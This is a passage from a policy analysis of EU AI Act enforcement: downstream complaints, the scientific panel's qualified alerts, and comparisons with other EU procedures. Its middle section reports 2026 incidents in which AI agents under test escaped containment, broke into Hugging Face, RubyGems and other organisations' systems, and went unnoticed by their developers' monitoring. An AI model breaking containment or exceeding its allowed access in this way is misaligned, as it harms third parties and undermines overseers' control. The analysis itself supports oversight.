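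The whistleblower tool is the only one of these channels that can easily carry the incident to the Office. Legal protection for the employee is less certain, because the Future of Life Institute notes that the Directive may not cover risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model. An employee can strengthen their position by identifying a related breach. For example, if the same weak security also protects a released systemic-risk model, they can report a suspected breach of Article 55. To be protected, they need reasonable grounds for the suspicion, but the Office does not have to confirm it.

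If nobody comes forward, the AI Office depends on the provider to report the incident. Outsiders are more likely to notice when the agent does damage outside the provider's own systems, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Incidents in a provider's own products

Some incidents are hard to bring to the AI Office through either channel, even after a model's release. If the patient had asked the model provider's own chatbot about her swollen jaw, the Porto firm would not have been involved, so it could not have kept the log, tested the update and complained. Other downstream providers would not have known about her case.

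The patient could save the conversation, but she could not use the Article 85 tool to allege that the provider had hidden the incident. She could send the conversation to a panel member, who could test whether the chatbot gave other users the same advice. Only the provider could search its logs to find out how often the chatbot had given that advice and whether other users had reported harm.

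## The official record and the incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped onto the internet, and some broke into other organisations' systems. The companies, one of the victims and independent researchers made the incidents public. Neither the Commission nor the journalists who covered the incidents mention a downstream complaint or a qualified alert, although both routes opened while the incidents were becoming public.

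### The panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, two months before the panel could issue alerts. It appointed no more than three nationals of any one country. According to the Commission, the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

By the end of November, the panel had held two regular meetings and a special one. The special meeting was on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President in charge of technology. It covered incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors.

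The second regular meeting, on 23 November, was the first that members could attend in person. The AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited them to propose their own topics. The members then discussed what their initial work should cover in five areas: model evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The panel was therefore still planning its work almost six months after its appointment. Members can prepare an alert without such a plan, but after meeting in person only once, they may not have been ready to agree on an alert.

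### Use of the two routes so far

The Commission's reports on the November meetings of the panel and the AI Board do not mention any alert or give a number of downstream complaints. The Board's meeting would have been a natural occasion to discuss an alert, because the AI Office must inform the Board before acting on one. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists a discussion of recent AI incidents on 18 November and a presentation by the panel's chair, but describes both in only a few words.

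Downstream providers could have complained, for example about missing documentation, and the panel could have issued alerts, without any public record. Panel members have signed declarations of confidentiality, the AI Office handles complaints confidentially, and a firm that has complained about its supplier has good reason not to publicise it.

The silence is slightly better evidence about alerts than about complaints. If the Office had acted on an alert, the news might well have leaked from the Board, but an alert that the Office closed without acting might never have reached the member states. The routes had also been open for only about four months by early December, including the August holidays.

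### The containment incidents

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dates the break-in to 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was testing how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, and during the test they left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and went to the police before anyone knew who was responsible, according to *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small European technology firms. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*).

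Two earlier OpenAI incidents became public only in September. In one, the company's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months. In the other, its agents used RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days from 12 May and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI says its agents were only trying to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

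Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Google's Gemini did much the same to three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

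| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | RubyGems suspends new registrations |
| 1 June | The Commission appoints the scientific panel |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 2 August | The two routes open and the Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first information requests, on general subjects |
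| 5 September | OpenAI confirms the wiki incident |
| 11 September | Independent researchers publish their findings on RubyGems |
| 18 September | Google discloses the Gemini incident |
| 9 October | The panel holds its special meeting |
| By 14 October | The AI Office sends information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents |
| 23 November | The panel holds its second regular meeting |
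| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may be close |

### What OpenAI reported to the AI Office

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which does not give the date of the report. The Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July at the latest, so the report was due by 26 July.

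OpenAI had not filed a formal report about RubyGems when the Commission answered Euractiv's questions, a week after the researchers published their findings. A spokesperson said that the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Soares writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the Act required a report. Euractiv is more cautious and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

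The researchers allege that the agents tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. If the agents only collected public information, the incident was probably not serious as the Act defines the term. The researchers' evidence could show that OpenAI's account was incomplete, but the AI Office would need the company's logs to establish what the agents tried to do.

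Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Citing Reuters, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but declined to say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both seem to rely on the same Commission warning from early September, that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one may have misunderstood it.

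Whichever account is right, the wiki incident shows both reasons a regulator would want other sources. OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents, and outside researchers found them. Reuters established that the company's leaders knew about the incident weeks before they said anything publicly.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly, because the Hugging Face break-in was the most serious of its known incidents. A narrow interpretation may well be lawful, but it leaves the Office without routine reports of smaller escapes. Such reports could reveal failing containment before an agent does serious damage.

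In the RubyGems and wiki incidents, independent researchers bypassed self-reporting by publishing what OpenAI had not yet disclosed. They did not need a majority of the scientific panel or an alleged infringement to do so. Publication also put pressure on the company to respond, but it set no deadline for the AI Office and gave the researchers no right to an answer.

### The panel's part in the information requests

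The AI Office's first information requests, in August, covered security, independent testing and how providers monitor their models after release. They were not specifically about the incidents. Soares cites an Agence Europe report that put the number of recipients at more than 30.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the Office documents about the incidents. The Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin, who relies on the Euronews article *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (14 October 2026).

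The European Commission says that since the special meeting, the panel has contributed questions to the Commission's requests to the two companies. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and security as a result. According to a news report that Uuk summarised in late November, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The special meeting also covered this subject, but it is not known whether the panel proposed the question.

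It is also unclear how many rounds of questions there were. Euronews reported the requests five days after the special meeting, while the report in Uuk's newsletter describes a request for "additional information". That request may have been a second round, or the report may be a later account of the first. If there was only one round, the panel had at most five days to contribute, so its members can hardly have done much research of their own.

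The panel contributed these questions as an adviser. It did not issue an alert, which would have required a majority vote and obliged the Office to act on it or close it. Advice may still have been more efficient, since a good question from one expert can go into a request within days.

The question about every breach of containment is particularly useful because it also covers incidents too minor for a provider to have to report. The answers could show whether the known incidents were exceptions. But they come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the panel mainly improved self-reporting in 2026 and did not give the Office an independent source of information.

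The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could do so in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Euronews calls the matter an investigation, as do Fischer and Presta. That is reasonable in everyday language, but the stage at which the companies could face fines has not begun.

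### Whether an alert would have added anything

An alert about the Hugging Face break-in would have had mainly procedural value. It would have added little to what the AI Office knew about the event, because OpenAI had reported it and both companies had described it publicly.

If the panel had sent a complete alert on 3 August, the first working day it could, the Office would have had until 17 August to use one of its powers or close the alert. Euronews reported the requests about the incidents on 14 October, 12 weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. An alert might have brought these requests forward by about eight weeks, but the Office could also have closed it without acting. To send it, 31 members of a new panel would have had to agree in the middle of summer, with little evidence beyond what the two companies had published.

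An alert does not require an infringement, so issuing one could also have avoided part of the dispute over whether the companies' duties apply to models being tested. The companies could still have objected that the panel cannot issue alerts about unreleased research models.

The panel had more opportunity to contribute something new on the RubyGems incident. OpenAI and the researchers disagreed about what the agents had tried to do, and OpenAI had not filed a report. Panel members with experience of cyberattacks could have examined the researchers' evidence and told the Office how convincing it was. They could have done this informally, but an alert would have recorded the judgement of a majority of the panel and forced the Office to respond.

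The panel would still have had to show a concrete risk at Union level. Four days of closed registrations at one software registry might not be enough. The case would be stronger if the panel treated the incidents at RubyGems, the wiki and Hugging Face as one pattern of agents leaving OpenAI's test environments. The incidents at Anthropic and Google could support the argument that the problem is general, but the panel would probably need separate alerts about those companies' models.

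### What downstream providers could have known

OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers had almost no chance of discovering these incidents. The agents ran in the companies' own tests, and a firm like the one in Porto sees only the requests and answers in its own product. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out that one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. But OpenAI had switched off the model's safety restrictions for the test, so a customer who tested the commercial version might not have seen the same behaviour.

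The victims were much better placed to provide evidence. Hugging Face had logs of the intrusion, and without its own investigation there would be no second account of the event. If Hugging Face is a downstream provider, it might even have been able to complain, since a complainant apparently need not use the model it complains about. It could then have sent the AI Office its logs and alleged that OpenAI had failed to limit a systemic risk.

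Hugging Face would have had to wait to complain, however. It did not know whom to accuse until OpenAI's part in the break-in came to light, and the right to complain did not apply until 2 August. By then the AI Office could simply ask Hugging Face for its logs.

A victim that does not make an AI product has no right to complain under Article 89, however good its evidence. This could well apply to the organisation behind RubyGems, the owner of the wiki and some of the organisations that Claude and Gemini entered. The Act gives the right to the model provider's customers, who are most likely to notice a fault in a model's answers. It does not provide for cases where an agent damages the systems of a company with no connection to the agent's developer.

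The outside laboratory that was testing Gemini may also have known about the break-ins long before the public did, but a testing contract does not make a laboratory a downstream provider. A member of the laboratory's staff could have used the Commission's whistleblower tool.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

The Commission says that the duties of providers of the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. It told Soares this in September, when she asked about the incidents. Virkkunen took the same position in an interview on 9 October, the day of the panel's special meeting (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)).

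The main objection is that Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. The evaluation was internal, the model he discusses was unreleased, and in his view Article 55 applies only to models on the market. He concludes that the AI Office has no clear channel for receiving reports of such an incident.

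Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on the question. He describes the Act as product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market. An agent that escapes from a laboratory can do harm without ever being placed on the market as a product.

The simplest of the Commission's replies is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when OpenAI tested it, so the exclusion should not apply to Sol's part in the incident. This holds even though OpenAI has said that an internal research model was chiefly responsible. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version of Sol without safeguards, which it had never sold. That answer is weak, because providers must assess the risks of a released model, and testing it without its safeguards is one way to do so.

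Article 2(8) also states that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. That definition fits an accidental escape badly, even if the agent reaches the real world by entering another company's systems.

The Commission could also rely on a provider's duties for its other models. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a company already sells models similar to the one that escaped, it has reason to reconsider whether they pose the same danger. This argument works well for the duty to assess and limit risks, but it is less convincing for the duty to report an incident that involved only an unreleased model.

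Even if the Act covers a model under test, the provider must report only serious incidents, and commentators also disagree about whether the Hugging Face break-in was one. Fischer and Presta doubt it, since nobody died or was injured, no critical infrastructure failed and no property was seriously damaged. They add that the Commission's guidance, which includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, is not binding. Maarten Herbosch considers the break-in reportable. The same name appears on the Commission's list of panel members, so at least one member has probably taken a public position.

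Regulators could partly avoid both disputes because OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the two companies are keeping their commitments under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. But the Code cannot extend the Act to models that the Act excludes.

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies will probably cite the testing exclusion in their defence, and the EU courts may have to decide how much it covers. Their decision would affect alerts as well as reports.

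### Whether the rules and the AI Office are adequate

Virkkunen said on 9 October that Europe is "well equipped" because the AI Act is in place and covers a model's whole life cycle. A Commission spokesperson had said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission has broad legal powers, including the power to have a model withdrawn from the market, but to use them well it has to know what is happening inside the companies.

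In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain focused on this difficulty in an open letter to the European Council, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify these claims, for instance about computing power and evaluation results. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made a similar point in July, writing that self-reporting by the party at fault "is not verification".

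The incidents largely support this criticism. Outsiders had to reveal the RubyGems and wiki incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents that the AI Office found inadequate. The Hugging Face case supports the present system better, because OpenAI reported the break-in and let outsiders investigate it. But Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in and made it public, so the case cannot show whether OpenAI would have reported an incident that nobody else had noticed.

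Downstream complaints and alerts would provide little of the verification that the letter calls for. The original records stay with the company, so the AI Office would need staff to demand them or test the model itself.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the size of the unit responsible at 36 people in late July. A Commission official put the AI Office's total staff that month at 145, including 38 in its AI safety team. These are probably two counts of the same unit, so the difference is not evidence of growth. Both figures predate the requests about the incidents, and the Office may have hired more people since. A unit of that size has roughly one employee for each provider that received an information request in August.

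By early October, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office has the powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise. Uuk has argued that information requests are a necessary first step but are not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

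Eighteen weeks after its powers began, the Commission had asked questions about the incidents but had not opened proceedings. Some of this delay is defensible, because the Commission needs evidence that will survive a challenge in court, and the argument over the testing exclusion is a reason to prepare carefully. It is harder to explain why its formal questions about the Hugging Face break-in came so late, since OpenAI had acknowledged the incident before the powers began.

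The panel's 60 members give the Office expertise it would struggle to recruit, and their questions have already helped it. But if they issued an alert, the Office's small staff would have to follow it up while also working on OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

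## What similar complaint and alert procedures in EU law have produced

Neither route has a public record yet, so older EU procedures are the best guide to what they may produce. Downstream complaints resemble complaints under competition law and tip-offs under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms. Qualified alerts resemble warnings that a board of central bankers issues about financial risks, and alerts that consumer organisations send about companies that mistreat their customers.

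### Complaints under competition law

EU competition law prohibits cartels and the abuse of a dominant market position. Anyone with a "legitimate interest", such as a competitor or customer harmed by the conduct, can make a formal complaint to the Commission. The complainant has to fill in a demanding form about the infringement, the market and the firms affected, usually with a lawyer's help.

*Commission Regulation (EC) No 773/2004* (2004) requires the Commission to send the complainant its reasons if it does not want to pursue the complaint, and to allow time for a reply. The complaint is treated as withdrawn if the complainant doesn't reply. If the complainant replies but the Commission does not change its mind, the complainant is entitled to a formal decision with reasons, which it can challenge in court. Article 89 of the AI Act does not give downstream providers this right.

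The *Automec II* judgment of 1992 set the limits of the right. Automec, an Italian car dealer, had lost its BMW contract and wanted the Commission to act against BMW. The Commission refused, partly because Automec had already taken the dispute to an Italian court, and the EU court upheld the refusal. A complainant therefore cannot force the Commission to investigate. The Commission must give reasons so that judges can review its decision, according to the text on BAILII, a free database of judgments.

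*Abolishing Formal Complaints?* (Brook, Cseres and Van Rompuy, 2023) reports that the Commission formally rejected 86 antitrust complaints between 2009 and 2021, about seven a year. The figures come from Van Rompuy's earlier study, *The European Commission's Handling of Non-priority Antitrust Complaints* (2022). Only about half of complainants reply to the Commission's first letter, so the 86 decisions may represent around 170 complaints that the Commission did not want to pursue, or 13 a year.

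The success rate is unknown, because these figures leave out the complaints that the Commission took up. EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024) gives 225 enforcement decisions from May 2004 to August 2024, about 11 a year. But many of those cases began without a complaint, for instance when a cartel member confessed in the hope of avoiding a fine.

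When the Commission rejected a complaint because the case was not important enough for the EU as a whole, the median time from complaint to decision was 32 months, and the longest was nine years. The Commission has a non-binding target of four months for telling complainants what it plans to do. If the Porto firm complained in November 2026 about the unreported incident and waited 32 months, it would get its answer in July 2029, when the provider would probably have replaced the model several times.

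Complainants challenged 21 of the 86 rejections in court and won twice. *Rights of Complainants Before the European Commission* (Kozak and Mainardi, 2023) describes the case of an association of watch repairers that accused watchmakers of refusing to sell repairers spare parts. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2008, and the court annulled the rejection in 2010 because of a clear error. The Commission rejected the complaint again in a longer decision in 2014, which the court upheld in 2017.

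According to Kozak and Mainardi, neither of the two complainants who won in court has since persuaded the Commission to open proceedings. Kozak represented one of them, so she has an interest in the subject, but Brook and colleagues describe the same pattern.

### What competition complaints have contributed

Complaints have nevertheless led to some of the Commission's largest cases. In *Google Shopping*, it received more than 20 complaints over four years from companies such as price comparison sites, which could see in their own traffic figures that Google was sending them fewer visitors. In 2017, more than seven years after the first complaint, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison service in search results.

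The number of complaints probably mattered in this case. One site's loss of visitors could have had many causes, but when many rivals reported similar losses, a shared cause was harder to dismiss. Complaints about an AI model may also be persuasive only when several customers report the same fault. Since the AI Office handles complaints confidentially, those customers might not know about each other's complaints, and the Office would have to notice the pattern itself.

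Publicity can also influence whether the Commission pursues a complaint. Two speed skaters complained about a rule that let their international federation ban athletes for taking part in unauthorised races. Kozak and Mainardi write that the case fell outside the Commission's priorities until well-known supporters of the skaters took it up on Twitter. The Commission ruled against the federation in 2017. Few downstream providers could organise such a campaign, and those that want to stay on good terms with their supplier would not try.

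The Commission may soon abolish formal complaints in competition law. The European Union's *Case Prioritisation and Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026), a paper for an OECD meeting, says that rejecting them takes significant time and resources away from more important cases. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that a proposal for new procedural rules was due in the third quarter of 2026.

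Brook and colleagues oppose abolition. They argue that the duty to give reasons makes the Commission examine complaints properly, even if complainants rarely win in court, and that people would have less incentive to come forward without it. The first argument is plausible, but the figures cannot confirm it because they do not show how carefully the Commission would have worked without the duty. The second is harder to apply to *Google Shopping*, where the complainants had a lot of money at stake and might have written to the Commission anyway.

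For AI models, the delay matters more than the right to appeal. A short explanation after six weeks would help the Porto firm decide whether to collect more evidence or change supplier, but a decision it could challenge in court would be no help if it came only in 2029. The firm should at least get a reply. People who send the Commission informal tips about competition are entitled to a reply under its Code of Good Administrative Behaviour, and since the code covers the staff's dealings with the public generally, it should apply to the AI Office too.

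### Tip-offs under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", a small group of very large platform companies that includes Apple, Alphabet and Meta. Under Article 27, anyone, including competitors, business customers and ordinary users, can tell the Commission or a national authority about a gatekeeper's conduct. The Commission is free to decide what to do with the information and need not follow it up.

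Because the Commission does not have to decide on each tip-off, there are no formal rejections to count or waiting times to measure. However, it has acted under both competition law and the Digital Markets Act against Apple's restrictions on how app makers could tell iPhone users about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Spotify complained under competition law in March 2019, and the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion five years later, in March 2024. That case covered only music streaming apps. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened proceedings about the restrictions in March 2024, the month Apple's duties began to apply, and fined it €500 million 13 months later, in April 2025.

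The weaker rights of informants can explain little of this difference in speed. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to let app makers promote such offers, so the Commission did not have to prove that Apple dominated a market and had abused its position. It had also learned much about the practice from the first case.

Some duties under the AI Act are similarly clear, such as the duty to give customers documentation, so the AI Office could deal with a complaint about missing documents fairly quickly. Whether a provider has adequately assessed a systemic risk is much more a matter of judgement, so a complaint about that could take as long as a competition case.

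A public complaint has also produced a result within days. In early March 2024, Apple closed a developer account belonging to Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Epic had criticised Apple's plans for complying with the Digital Markets Act. Epic announced the closure on 6 March, and the Commission asked Apple for an explanation. On 8 March, Epic said Apple had agreed to restore the account. Epic had been fighting Apple in public and in court for years and had the money to continue, so its success is weak evidence of how a small firm would fare if a model provider closed its account.

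The AI Act lets fewer people complain than the Digital Markets Act does, but it gives them slightly more rights. Downstream providers have a right to a hearing, which the Digital Markets Act does not give to people who send a tip-off under its Article 27.

### Warnings from the European Systemic Risk Board

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the 2008 financial crisis to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. National central bank governors hold most of the votes. The other voting members are the leaders of the European Central Bank, the heads of the EU's financial supervisory authorities, a member of the Commission and a few advisers, most of them academics.

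Under Regulation 1092/2010, the ESRB issues a warning when it finds a significant risk. It can also recommend particular steps to a government or supervisor if two-thirds of the votes cast are in favour. Those who receive a recommendation must report what they have done, or justify doing nothing, to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council. It cannot fine anyone or order them to act.

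A warning alone does not trigger this duty. A qualified alert is more like a warning, because the scientific panel describes a danger and the AI Office chooses the response. The Office's two-week deadline is much shorter than the time most replies to the ESRB take, but the Office does not have to give reasons if it does nothing.

The ESRB's work on housing loans gives some idea of how warnings and recommendations differ in practice. In November 2016, it warned eight countries that high household debt or overvalued homes could threaten their financial systems. In 2019, it judged that six of them had not done enough and sent them recommendations. Austria received one in December 2021. The eighth country, the United Kingdom, had left the EU by then.

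Austria's authorities responded to the 2016 warning with non-binding guidance on responsible lending, published in 2018. Austria introduced binding limits in August 2022, about eight months after the 2021 recommendation to do so. For example, home buyers normally had to pay at least a tenth of the price themselves.

The duty to explain may have contributed to this change, but so may other factors. Austrian house prices had continued to rise, the country's own supervisors were dissatisfied with how banks followed the guidance, and the recommendation was more specific than the warning. The scientific panel would find it hard to match that specificity, since Article 90 requires it to describe a risk but not to propose a remedy.

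The ESRB also has more authority than the panel. Its voting members run central banks, and some of them help carry out its recommendations in their own countries. The panel's sixty part-time experts, most of them academics, have no comparable influence over the AI Office. The central bankers also have detailed statistics on loans and house prices, while the panel must ask the Commission to obtain a provider's documents.

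The panel's lack of known alerts after six months is not unusual compared with the ESRB's early record. The ESRB held its first meeting in January 2011 and adopted its first recommendation, on lending in foreign currencies, that September. It issued its first housing warnings more than five years later and has since issued them in batches every two or three years. The panel is likewise unlikely to send the AI Office a steady flow of alerts.

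### Alerts from consumer organisations

National consumer authorities work together on infringements that affect several EU countries, in a network that the Commission coordinates. Regulation 2017/2394 lets selected outside bodies send this network an "external alert" about a suspected infringement. These bodies include consumer and trade associations and the European Consumer Centres, which help people with purchases from other countries. The authorities don't have to act on an alert.

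In February 2021, the European consumer organisation BEUC and 18 of its members sent an alert about TikTok. They accused the company of breaching several consumer rights, for instance by failing to protect children from hidden advertising. The network opened a formal dialogue with TikTok 101 days later, on 28 May 2021. Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC, led the talks with its Swedish counterpart (CCPC, 2021).

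The network closed the case in June 2022, 16 months after the alert. EUbusiness' *TikTok commits to align with EU rules to protect consumers* (2022) reports that TikTok had agreed to change its practices. One change, described in TikTok's *Proposed Commitments* (2022), extended its rules on labelling paid content, and the switch for applying the label, to all users in the European Economic Area. TikTok had already made this change when it published the commitments, so the alert may have influenced the company before the dialogue ended.

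Two weeks before the case closed, BEUC told the authorities in *One year has passed and TikTok continues to infringe EU consumer rights* (2022) that the infringements were continuing. It was dissatisfied when the authorities ended the dialogue anyway, and issued a press release headed *Investigation into TikTok closed with important questions unresolved* (2022). Cantero Gamito and Micklitz found in *Too much or too little?* (2023), a report published by BEUC, that the case had exposed too much uncertainty about the procedure.

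*Now is the time to strengthen cooperation for better enforcement* (2026), a joint statement by BEUC and the network of European Consumer Centres (ECC-Net), says that several other alerts have been pending for years and that senders learn too little about their progress. Both organisations want a larger role, so they have reason to stress these faults, but they also write that their alerts have changed how companies behave. The European Commission (2024) likewise concluded that the regulation had been useful against widespread infringements, though it wanted stronger enforcement.

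An alert about a car rental company shows how authorities can misjudge outside evidence. According to ECC-Net's *Strengthening cross-border enforcement by revising Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC)* (2026), one European Consumer Centre attached figures on the complaints that the centres had received in each country. Several authorities replied that they had received one complaint or none, without taking account of the centres' much higher figures for the same countries. Customers who rent a car on holiday often don't complain to the authority at home, so the authorities' low numbers were weak evidence that few customers had problems.

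The AI Office could make the same mistake. If the scientific panel warned it about dangerous medical advice and the provider had reported no incidents, the Office might conclude that the problem was rare, even though the provider may have failed to report incidents. ECC-Net wants authorities to consult their national centre before they dismiss an alert as irrelevant. The Office would benefit from a similar step before closing an alert, such as asking the panel how it found the fault and repeating a few of the tests.

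The AI Office has a clear advantage over the consumer network because the Commission can already fine model providers itself. It can act on an alert about a model without waiting for authorities in several countries to agree. In the TikTok case, the Commission had to work through national authorities and could not fine the company itself. On 11 November 2026, it proposed to change this for large cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026).

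### The six procedures compared

| Procedure | Who may use it | Threshold | Deadline for a response | Duty to answer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition complaint | Anyone with a legitimate interest; member states | Detailed form on an alleged infringement | Four months for a first indication, not binding | Reasoned decision if the complainant maintains a rejected complaint | The Commission has promised to publish rejections |
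| Tip-off under the Digital Markets Act | Anyone | Conduct of a gatekeeper that the law covers | None | No duty to follow up | Not required |
| ESRB recommendation | The ESRB's voting members | Significant risk; two-thirds of votes cast | Set in each recommendation | Act or explain | If two-thirds of votes cast favour it |
| External consumer alert | Selected consumer and trade bodies | Suspected infringement | None for the alert itself | No duty to act | Not required |
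| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Providers of AI systems with a model built in | Reasoned allegation of an infringement | None | Notice if ineligible; hearing before fining proceedings close | Not required |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a risk at EU level or a systemic-risk model | Two weeks | Use a power or close the alert; no reasons required | No clear duty |

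The qualified alert has the shortest binding deadline of the six procedures, but the consumer alerts suggest that a case can start quickly and still take a long time. The network took just over three months to open its dialogue with TikTok and more than a year to finish it. The AI Office could likewise meet its deadline by asking the provider a single question, then take much longer to deal with the answer.

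Downstream complaints are closer to tip-offs under the Digital Markets Act than to competition complaints, despite the name.

### Differences between the fields

These records are better evidence of how authorities respond to outsiders than of how much outsiders add, because none includes a count of the infringements or risks that the authorities would have missed without outside help. The Commission might have investigated Google without complaints, since price comparison sites were also criticising the company in public. The ESRB's members already knew about rising house prices from their own statistics.

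The number of possible cases also differs. Competition law applies to almost every business in the EU, yet it produced only about seven formal rejections a year. The AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models may apply to 5 to 15 companies. Many thousands of firms may build products on those companies' models, but it would be a mistake to predict how many will complain by scaling the competition figures.

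The older procedures have had much longer to develop than those in the AI Act. Companies have been able to complain about competition infringements since 1962, and specialised law firms know what the Commission expects. Even external consumer alerts, the newest procedure apart from tip-offs about gatekeepers, have existed since 2020. The first downstream complaints may be weaker than later ones because complainants will have no successful example to follow.

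Harm is also easier to notice in the older fields. A watch repairer knows when a manufacturer refuses to sell them a part, and a customer can see an unexpected charge on a bank statement. The Porto firm may not realise that a model update has made its assistant worse at recognising emergencies until a patient ends up in hospital, and it may then blame its own instructions. Faults in AI models could therefore lead to fewer complaints than they justify.

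But once someone suspects a fault in a model, the fault can be easier to demonstrate than an infringement of competition law. The AI Office can repeat a test itself as long as the provider still offers that version of the model, whereas a cartel may leave only a few emails, which its members can delete.

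## Whether dependent firms complain about their suppliers: surveys and studies

Before the AI Office can repeat a firm's tests, the firm has to notice a fault, suspect the model and be willing to accuse its supplier by name. There appears to be no published survey on whether European firms that build on other companies' models would accuse their suppliers. The closest evidence comes from food suppliers that sell to supermarkets and businesses that sell through online platforms. Both groups depend on much larger companies and have legal rights against them.

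### Why food suppliers stay silent

Directive 2019/633 bans large buyers of food from treating smaller suppliers unfairly, for instance by paying late or cancelling orders at short notice. Suppliers can complain to a national authority, which must protect their identity if they ask. Between 16 September and 20 December 2024, the European Commission surveyed suppliers and received 434 responses from firms that chose to take part. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Directive (EU) 2019/633 on unfair trading practices* (2025) gives the results, together with those of a separate panel of 81 small and medium-sized firms. Both surveys asked why firms had not taken unfair practices to the authority:

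| Reason | Supplier survey | Panel of 81 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation by the buyer | 29% | 15% |
| Doubt that the authority or a complaint would help | 19% | 19% |
| The practice is common in the sector | 19% | 11% |
| The firm could deal with it alone | 13% | 17% |
| The problem was not important enough | 5% | 4% |
| An association complained for the firm | 5% | Not listed |
| The firm did not know whom to contact | Not listed | 32% |

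The two columns are not strictly comparable, because panel firms could give several reasons, while the full results of the larger survey add up to about 100%. Fear was the most common answer in the larger survey. Its share was similar in the previous round, at 30%, according to the Irish farming news site Agriland. In the panel, the most common reason was that firms did not know whom to contact.

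Of the 52 panel firms that had a relevant experience and answered the question, 42 had not contacted the authority. Only two firms had filed a complaint.

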